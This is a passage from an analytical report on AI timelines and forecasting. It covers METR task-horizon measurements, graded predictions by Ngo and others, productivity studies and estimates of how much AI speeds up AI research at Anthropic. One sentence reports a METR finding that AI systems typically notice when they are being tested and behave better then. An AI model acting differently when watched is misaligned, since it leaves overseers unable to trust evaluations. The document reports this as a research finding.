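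Funding may also limit compute growth. The Next Web (October 2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, reports that the boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their operations bring in. SemiAnalysis is less worried, calculating that an AI company can pay up to $50 billion a year for a gigawatt of computing power and still sell its output for more than $100 billion, assuming it finds customers for all of it. Aschenbrenner agreed that growth would slow after the early 2030s, so the remaining disagreement is over whether AGI will arrive before then. Redwood Research expected compute growth to start slowing around 2029, which leaves less time for AGI to arrive before the slowdown than his essay suggests.

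The objection that has held up best is that high test scores don't show that an AI can do a job. Aschenbrenner's scale runs from preschooler to high-school student to PhD to AI researcher, as if these were levels of a single ability. Effective compute can be measured at least roughly, but there is no such measure for these labels, and GPT-4 was far below a high-school student at carrying out a plan that takes weeks. By his own GPQA figures, AI passed PhD level at answering science questions around the end of 2024. Two years later, AI companies still employ human researchers and rely on them.

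But the gap has narrowed a good deal. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) finds that AI often completes very large software projects when the results are easy to check, and expects faster progress in 2026 than in 2025 partly for that reason. Much of AI research is harder to check. It can take weeks and a great deal of computing power to learn whether an idea was any good, and a researcher has to choose which ideas to test. Aschenbrenner expected unhobbling to close the gap, but he had no trendline to extrapolate for it, even though it matters more for his 2027 date than any other part of his forecast.

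## Task-horizon measurements and the forecasts they changed

Aschenbrenner had trendlines for compute and algorithms, but none for the ability to complete long tasks. Since March 2025, METR, which measures AI capabilities, has published one. It plots the length of task each model can complete against the model's release date, and many forecasters now base their timelines on it. The idea is two years older than the measurement and came with predictions whose dates have now passed.

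### Ngo's proposal of 2023

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, thought it was becoming less useful to ask whether a system is AGI. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023), he proposed comparing AI with people who have limited time to work. He called a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get time *t* for each task.

A one-second AGI is compared with human experts who have one second per task, though the AI itself has no time limit. It recognises objects and ungrammatical sentences. A one-minute AGI answers questions about a short text, and a one-hour AGI sits exams and does most tasks in office jobs. A one-day AGI can review a scientific paper or develop an app, and a one-month AGI can found a company or make a discovery. A one-year AGI would beat human experts at basically everything, since people can nearly always split longer projects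 into parts.

Ngo expected long tasks to be hard for AI because the longer a model works, the less its situation resembles its training data. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and calendar time. He thought the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs and a couple of years from being one-hour AGIs.

He then listed ten things that AI would do by the end of 2025, each with a probability above 50%, and four that the best humans would still do better. The grades below are this report's own.

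| Prediction for the end of 2025 | Grade |
|---|---|
| AI designs, codes and distributes whole apps, though not the most complex | Right |
| AI understands its own situation as well as a human would | Partly right |
| AI generates coherent five-minute films | Partly right |
| AI beats any human at any computer task an office worker can do in ten minutes | Wrong |
| Humans still better at novels | Right |
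| Humans still better at pursuing a plan over several days | Right |
| Humans still better at scientific breakthroughs, though AI has proved at least one new theorem | Right |
| Humans still better at typical manual work | Right |

The table leaves out six predictions, including those about award-winning short stories and romantic attachments to chatbots, because their grades would depend too much on who judges them or how a survey words the question. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says AI systems are typically aware that someone is testing them and behave better when they are, but it is hard to check whether their self-awareness is "human-level". Video tools produced convincing short clips in 2025, but people had to edit them together to make anything longer.

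Ngo's most accurate predictions were about the limits of AI, so it is hard to dismiss his list as enthusiasm. But the human lead in theorems ended soon after his deadline. He also wrote that he actually expected most of the things on his list within two years, and had added nine months because other people might grade more strictly.

Ngo made his best forecast in the comments. Asked when AI would stay coherent over several days, he gave a "very haphazard" answer of six or seven years, assuming that *t* would grow tenfold every year and a half, or double every 5.4 months. He said he could be talked into doubling or halving the year and a half, which gives a doubling time of roughly 3 to 11 months. The doubling times METR has since published for its own task suite fall within that range, but its estimate from another software benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, was shorter, at around 70 days.

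Kokotajlo replied that growth would start slowly and then accelerate, because an AI that is good at half-hour tasks would generalise to longer ones and speed up AI research. Another reader, Steven Byrnes, doubted that length was the right measure. He argued that summarising a 10,000-page book and designing a new kind of laser sensor might both take a person a month, but the designer spends that month developing concepts that are not on the internet. Byrnes expected AI to manage the summary soon but thought language models would never be able to do the design work. Ngo accepted that AI would not master all month-long tasks at once, but thought it would master them closer together than people would otherwise expect.

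### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, credit Ngo with the idea and narrow it to something they could test. They assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take about a second. One eight-hour task requires a thirtyfold speedup of a program that tests trading strategies.

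METR first needed a length for each task, so it paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to make timed attempts at most of them. It collected over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. The researchers had no human times for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

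Each model then attempted each task about eight times as an agent, with tools and the ability to run code, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often on longer tasks. To turn this into a single number, the researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve running between 0 and 1, for each model:

P(success) = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

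Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's horizon and β is how steeply the probability of success falls with length. The fitting procedure finds the *h* and β that best match the model's successes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon.

The same curve gives the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. With natural logarithms, it is *h* × e^(−1.39/β). If β is 0.86 and the 50% horizon is one hour, the 80% horizon is 12 minutes, and the model completes a fifth of five-hour tasks. This fivefold gap is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

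Finally, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. The calculation of each model's horizon doesn't use release dates, so the method doesn't guarantee that the points will fall along a line.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though readers often misread it as how long a model works. Agents usually finish much faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. When GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, it always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length and always failed at another third, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

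### The measured values

Between 2019 and early 2025 the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Among models released in 2024 it doubled faster, every 143 days, but that estimate comes from few models.

In January 2026 METR revised its task suite, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. The revision cut the estimated doubling time of task horizons for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Changing the tasks alone made recent progress look about a quarter faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the revision, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 110 days, compared with threefold a year before 2024.

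| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 50 min | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min – 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 h | 5.3 – 66 h |
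| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 h | 8.5 – 55 h |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | – |

These values come from successive versions of the suite, so small differences between rows mean little.

March 2026 came thirteen months after the 50-minute horizon of February 2025. Over that period, a seven-month doubling time gives 50 × 2^(13/7) = 181 minutes, or about 3 hours, and a four-month doubling time gives 50 × 2^(13/4) minutes, or about 8 hours. The best measured value in March 2026 was higher than both, at 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Its interval starts at 5.3 hours, so the measurement is good evidence against the seven-month doubling time and fits the four-month one well enough.

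By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the revised suite take people longer than 16 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The tasks in the new suite are much longer and more open-ended. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the task horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

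METR also added tasks that call for judgement, and AI did much worse on them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Byrnes was right that tasks of the same length can differ enormously in difficulty for AI, though AI's proofs of famous conjectures count against the strongest version of his objection, at least in mathematics.

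### Forecasts of the horizon itself

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. They chose a month partly because Ngo had linked it to founding companies and making discoveries, and partly because new employees start to be useful after about a month. Their central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They added that if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued, the date would probably fall in 2027 or even late 2026.

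The faster trend has continued. Assuming a 40-hour working week, a one-month task horizon is about two doublings beyond GPT-6 Astra's. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI would reach that horizon in spring 2027. Even if growth slowed to the earlier pace of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach it in late 2027, well before METR's central estimate.

Some forecasters expected even faster growth. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting a horizon of 8 hours by then, if companies got very large reinforcement learning runs to work. GPT-5's horizon had just been measured at a little over 2 hours. Greenblatt calculated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 for 2024 and 210 historically, and concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but had not made a very large jump. Opus 4.6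 reached 8 hours about six months later.

*AI 2027* included a projection of AI's 80% time horizon in which each doubling took less time than the last, reaching 4 hours by the end of 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that GPT-5's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. One reader there called this strong evidence against the projection and couldn't see how any model would improve on GPT-5 eightfold that year. No model did, but AI reached 3 hours at 80% in April 2026, a sevenfold gain in eight months, or a doubling time of under three months. The projection was at least four months too early, a much smaller error than it seemed in August 2025.

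In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the task horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. She had worked out that the long-run trend implied just under 20 hours and added a little in case growth had sped up. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours.

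| Forecaster | Forecast | Score so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ngo, 2023 | Tenfold growth every 18 months | Close; software has grown faster |
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | One-month horizon in mid-2029 | Probably one to two years too late |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | 4 hours at 80% by the end of 2025 | At least four months too early |
| Todd, 2025 | 6 hours at 80% by the end of 2026 | Better than most, who said 3 |
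| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | Too low |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | Open, perhaps too high |

Cotra's second guess may turn out to be less accurate than the upper end of her first. The horizon is now about 40 hours, a working week, which is almost exactly her old 80th percentile. One more doubling by the end of December would bring it to only about 80 hours. However, her guess concerned tasks like those in the old suite, and the new suite is more open-ended, so this comparison may be unfair to her.

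*METR Time Horizons* also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning and could no longer raise that share quickly. A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year, the same rate the post reported in early 2026, so the slowdown hasn't started. The argument for a slowdown still seems sound, and the prediction has another year to come true.

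By 2026 the plot had become a standard argument for short timelines. The AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. *METR Time Horizons* used the recent pace to support a median of three years to AGI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits the plot with helping to start the campaign for a slowdown, whose supporters include Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

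### How precise the numbers are

Because there are so few long tasks, the best models' estimated horizons depend on a handful of results. Cotra counted 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours in the data for Opus 4.6. The model solved 14 of them at least once and 4 reliably. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits for METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors admitted having no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

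METR replies that the slope matters more than any single point. If the suite contains unusually easy tasks, they inflate every model's horizon by a similar factor and hardly change the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts as well as successful ones raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

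The reply doesn't address an error that grows with task length. Most of the longer tasks have only an expert's estimate of how long they take, not measured human times. If the experts systematically overestimate long tasks, the latest models' horizons are too long and the acceleration since 2024 is partly an illusion. ErnestScribbler raises a related possibility, that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which only METR's own data could settle. In that case the listed times for long tasks would be too short, and correcting them would lengthen the latest models' horizons.

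Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, found another problem when they replaced the straight line between log task length and difficulty with a flexible curve. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty rose steadily with length except between 2 and 30 minutes, where the curve was nearly flat. A model that can do 3-minute tasks can therefore do most 30-minute tasks. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger improvement, although both are tenfold steps on METR's plot.

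GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 50 minutes two years later, so the models crossed the flat stretch just when growth first seemed to speed up. Some of that early acceleration was probably an artefact. But the flat stretch can't explain the later growth, from under an hour to a working week, because all of it lies above that stretch. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth is exponential.

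### Whether horizons carry over to real work

The tasks are nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) applied a rougher version of the method to other fields and found that horizons varied by orders of magnitude. Horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. For Opus 4.5 that would be 3 to 7 minutes, which is why Ngo's prediction about ten-minute office tasks is marked "wrong" in the table above. The January note put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes. METR found similar exponential growth in the other fields, which suggests that AI is improving in them too, even where it lags behind software.

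Task length doesn't predict success everywhere, either. In a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which should reflect the hours it takes, and whether a model succeeded. The January note doesn't explain why.

Reliability is another limit, because some work isn't worth giving to a model that succeeds less than 98% of the time, and 80% horizons are already several times shorter than 50% ones. METR can't measure horizons at 99%. It would need around 300 very different tasks of each length, and a few broken ones would ruin the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, for example, no model could score 99%. METR replies that the 80% horizon has doubled about as fast as the 50% one (every 204 days in the original data), so it expects horizons at higher reliability to follow the same trend.

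The most serious objection is that the tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and an automatic score, while most jobs aren't like that. Companies also train models on tasks with checkable answers, so a benchmark made of such tasks will tend to overstate how well the models do other work. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", for example whether the situation changes while the agent is working, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Performance on the messier half improved about as fast as on the rest. This is some evidence that the trend extends to messier work, but even the messy tasks in the suite were scored automatically, so they leave out much of what makes real work messy.

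The people METR timed were also unfamiliar with each task. On a few real problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and AI did about as well as the contractors' times would suggest. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer a working week could take a colleague who knows the project 2 to 8 hours.

Companies have begun to publish figures from their own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these with METR-style horizons that Naam estimated from Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the best models of September, the estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI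 and 9 minutes at Google.

Horizons of 12 minutes and 27 hours are so far apart that they can hardly be measures of the same thing. If OpenAI's staff judged a task's length by how long it would take them, familiarity alone could account for a factor of 5 to 18, leaving a factor of only about 2 to 7 of the 33-fold gap to explain. Some of the rest may come from requests that no one could fulfil. Benchmark designers weed these out, but if a fifth of real requests are impossible or hopelessly vague, no model reaches 80% at any length. Naam also reconstructed the long horizons; METR never measured them. Even so, it would take a lot of special pleading to get from 12 minutes to a working week, and Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolating METR's trend would imply. Five months at one company is a short series, but it is the kind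 of evidence that would show the trend failing to carry over to real requests.

Epoch AI's experience supports the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

### What the trend adds to the record of 2021–2024

Almost none of the earlier forecasts mentioned task length. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, the superforecasters' AGI dates, the surveys of researchers and the Metaculus questions can't be scored against METR's plot, because none of them included an expected horizon for any year or a horizon that would count as AGI. METR drew the trend in 2025 by testing older models retrospectively, so forecasters in 2021 had no such trend to extrapolate.

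The trend does bear on some of the reasons behind the forecasts. In the discussion under Ngo's post, Kokotajlo explained why his dates were so much earlier than Cotra's. He thought Cotra expected AGI to need about 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms, because an AI would need a lot of training on long tasks to be good at them. He guessed 10²⁹, since he expected training on mostly short tasks and a little on longer ones to be enough. At the growth rates Epoch AI measured, the largest models passed 10²⁹ in about 2026. They now complete week-long software tasks with roughly a ten-millionth of the effective compute Kokotajlo attributed to Cotra's view, which favours him on this point. But they are not AGI, so 10²⁹ looks somewhat low.

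Kokotajlo's prediction that growth would accelerate has also done well. Doubling times fell from about 210 days to about 110, although part of the early fall may come from the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found. He had expected AI to handle nearly all half-hour intellectual tasks in 2026, and to be automating much of AI research by then. The horizon for software tasks passed half an hour in early 2025, but the horizon for all tasks clearly hasn't, judging by how AI does at operating a computer by sight.

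Erdil did not shorten his forecast further in early 2025 because he had seen no surprising gains in coherence over long tasks. The task horizon has grown more than twentyfold since o3 came out that April. By his own reasoning, this should shorten his forecast, unless he thinks coherence on tidy software tasks is not the kind that matters.

As with the compute trends, somebody has to choose a threshold before this one can give a date for AGI. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026:

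| Horizon needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | Spring 2027 | Late 2027 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | Mid-2028 | Around the start of 2030 |

Cotra doubts that the second row matters much for software. A one-hour bug fix is hard to divide among several people, but teams routinely split a year-long project into pieces of a few weeks. If AI agents can complete 80-hour pieces, with other agents planning the work and keeping records, they might make steady progress on projects of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting up a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. Her colleague has suggested instead measuring difficulty by how long a whole team would need.

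An AGI could be said to have an infinite time horizon, in which case the horizon's growth must become faster than exponential at some point. Nobody has enough data to tell how much faster. According to the January note, the choice of assumption here can by itself move the AI Futures Project's date for an Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

A longer horizon doesn't translate directly into faster research either. If a model's horizon doubles, its user may have to step in half as often, but each failure is likely to be more complicated and take longer to fix. To calculate the time saved, researchers would have to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the results and doing the remaining work themselves.

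## How much AI speeds up AI research by late 2026

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports a small trial that METR ran in 2025. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for about five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved about 20%. Screen recordings showed that they spent less time writing code and more time prompting, waiting and checking when using AI.

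These programmers knew their projects very well, so AI helped them less than it would help a newcomer. The tools date from early 2025, and the slowdown is now out of date. But the programmers also overrated their own speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 divided by 0.80), which still matters because much of the evidence about AI companies consists of what their staff believe about their own speed.

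METR began a second trial in August 2025 and published interim results the following February (METR, 2026). Programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, and their interval also included zero. But many participants had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, presumably the ones where it helped most. METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger and that measuring it would require a different trial design.

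### From more code to more research

Programmers produce more code with AI. "AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review" (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer did double, and the share that were later reversed did not rise. However, developers under such an order could also raise the count by splitting their work into smaller changes.

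Users may see much less of the gain. According to MIT Sloan's "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?" (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a much larger increase in code, with each of the company's engineers contributing eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI took over much of the writing. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

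Kwa (2026), lead author on METR's time-horizon paper, estimated how much faster the researchers themselves had become. In all his models, the gain from coding agents alone was more than twofold, assuming a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. He presented this as his own opinion, and some of his METR colleagues disagree.

A common formula in economics shows how much depends on that assumption. If coding has a weight of *w* in research output, eight times as much code multiplies the output by 8^*w*, which is 2 when the weight is a third and 2.8 when it is half. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, 2.8 times the activity came with 1.3 times the releases, which corresponds to a weight of about a quarter. At that weight, Anthropic's extra code would make its researchers only 1.7 times as productive. Releasing an app is very different from improving a language model, so this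 is a rough check at best, but it shows that Kwa's twofold gain isn't a safe minimum.

Anthropic had suggested a larger figure in April 2026, a fourfold productivity gain from its model Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold gain would make the company indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood thought a gain that large was very unlikely.

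### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

These figures all describe how much people produce. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how fast the company's models were improving. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, had access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

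The public part of their case relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, so it could include models Anthropic never released. It then compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

| METR's estimate | Speed-up | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AECI since October 2025, main analysis | 1.9 | 1.5–2.8 (95% interval) |
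| AECI under other analysis choices | – | 1.1–2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 | – |
| Overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2 | 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its earlier rate, so it made roughly as much progress in one year as it previously had in two. The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks. Changing those assumptions produced the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

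METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. But EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence for this share and that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it. One researcher said, plausibly, that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

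AI still could not make major contributions to the core parts of model training without human help, though some researchers saw "signs of life".

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

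*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that METR accepts no payment from AI companies and is funded by donations, though the companies do give it free use of their models. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's staff had not expected much acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. It is therefore hard to dismiss the result as evaluators finding what they were looking for. But outsiders can check only that Anthropic's scores rose faster, and must rely on METR's explanation of why.

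Anthropic's own estimates had been moving in the same direction. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic privately gave a central estimate just below twofold and added that the speed-up might plausibly be above that. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from one of the private indicators. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

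### Cotra's arithmetic

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) tried to estimate how much more. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

Cotra's calculation starts with growth in effective compute, of which researchers can speed up only the part that comes from algorithms. Suppose that in a normal year algorithms and compute each contribute one unit of progress, two in all. Doubling the pace means four units a year. Compute still contributes one, so algorithms must contribute the other three, which means improving three times as fast as usual. If algorithms normally account for two thirds of progress, they need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's range was 2.5 to 3, which she widened to 2 to 3 because both the size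 of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Next, researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so faster researchers alone don't produce proportionally faster algorithms. Cotra used a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard economic formula, and gave labour and experiments equal weight:

Algorithmic progress ∝ labour^½ × experiment compute^½

With the same experiment compute, speeding up algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times the labour, because the labour required increases with the square of the speed-up.

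Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, AI companies kept up a steady pace by adding staff and computers every year. If algorithms have now been improving 2.4 times as fast for six months, researchers have used up more than 14 months' worth of ideas at the old pace. They are working on problems they would otherwise have reached about eight months later, with more colleagues, so AI also has to make up for those missing colleagues. She therefore raised her estimate to about 10, which she called very uncertain.

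A tenfold uplift in this sense would increase output much more than hiring ten times the staff, because a team of ten never gets ten times as much done as one person. Cotra compares it to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside.

### How far the assumptions matter

Cotra's steps can be written as two formulas. If overall progress speeds up by a factor *S* and algorithms normally account for a share *s* of it, algorithms must improve *a* = 1 + (*S* − 1)/*s* times as fast. If labour has weight *w* in finding better algorithms, the labour uplift is *a*^(1/*w*). The table uses *s* = ½ and leaves out the last step, which accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

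| Overall speed-up due to AI | Speed-up in algorithms | Uplift if labour counts for two thirds | Uplift if labour counts for half | Uplift if labour counts for a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 14 |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 9.0 | 27 |

The row for 1.7 fits METR's estimates best, because 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is 0.72, which added to 1 gives about 1.7. Cotra's equal weights then give an uplift of about 6, but nobody has measured the weight, and modest changes to it move the uplift anywhere from about 4 to 14. METR's overall range starts at a speed-up of 1.3. Even if AI caused all of that speed-up, the uplift would be 2 or 3, which is impressive but not extraordinary.

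The Cobb–Douglas formula also assumes that more labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If it can't, there is a limit to how much progress speeds up when researchers work faster, and the pace might never double however fast they work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but METR's analysis of bottlenecks is redacted.

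Cotra's calculation could instead overstate how much the researchers have sped up, because it leaves out the possibility that AI makes the experiments themselves more productive. An AI that writes more efficient code, or spots a pointless experiment before anyone runs it, saves computing power as well as time. The speedup would also be smaller than Cotra calculated if Anthropic had moved more of its computing power into experiments.

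Cotra found it striking that her tenfold uplift was close to the roughly twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's employees reported. The employees' figure came from informal polls on the company's Slack, where people voted with emoji, and METR gave it little weight. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". If the employees overestimated by the same factor as participants in the 2025 trial, their uplift would still be eightfold, but nobody knows whether people misjudge a large gain by the same factor as a small one.

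The equal-weight column fits some earlier evidence. One of the AI Futures Project's November forecasts assumes that AI was speeding up overall progress 1.2-fold in May 2026. That corresponds to a labour uplift of about 2, which is roughly Kwa's lower bound for the same quarter and well under the fourfold gain that Redwood Research doubted. By November the calculated uplift is nearly 6, so it tripled in half a year, as did Anthropic's own numbers, which rose from 4 to 12. The two series would agree if Anthropic consistently overstated the uplift twofold, but with only two points in each, the match may well be a coincidence.

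### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later since it published *AI 2027*. Its changing view of how much AI speeds up AI research before fully automating it explains much of this movement.

| When | Forecast or grade |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* has research automating itself in 2027, though Kokotajlo's median is already 2028 |
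| December 2025 | A new model puts full automation of coding about 3–5 years later than the old one did |
| Early 2026 | The group grades progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to 75% |
| Spring 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the update's authors expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 |

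The AI Futures Project said its December 2025 model gave later dates largely because the group had become "less bullish on pre-full-automation AI R&D speedups". That correction now looks wrong. Less than a year later, METR's assessment implied a speed-up of 1.7 due to AI. Lifland and colleagues place this five months ahead of *AI 2027*, which reaches that figure in about April 2027. Events had run behind the scenario on most of the things the group graded, but if METR is right, they are ahead of it on the AI R&D speed-up, which drives the rest of the scenario.

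In November the group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. It used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
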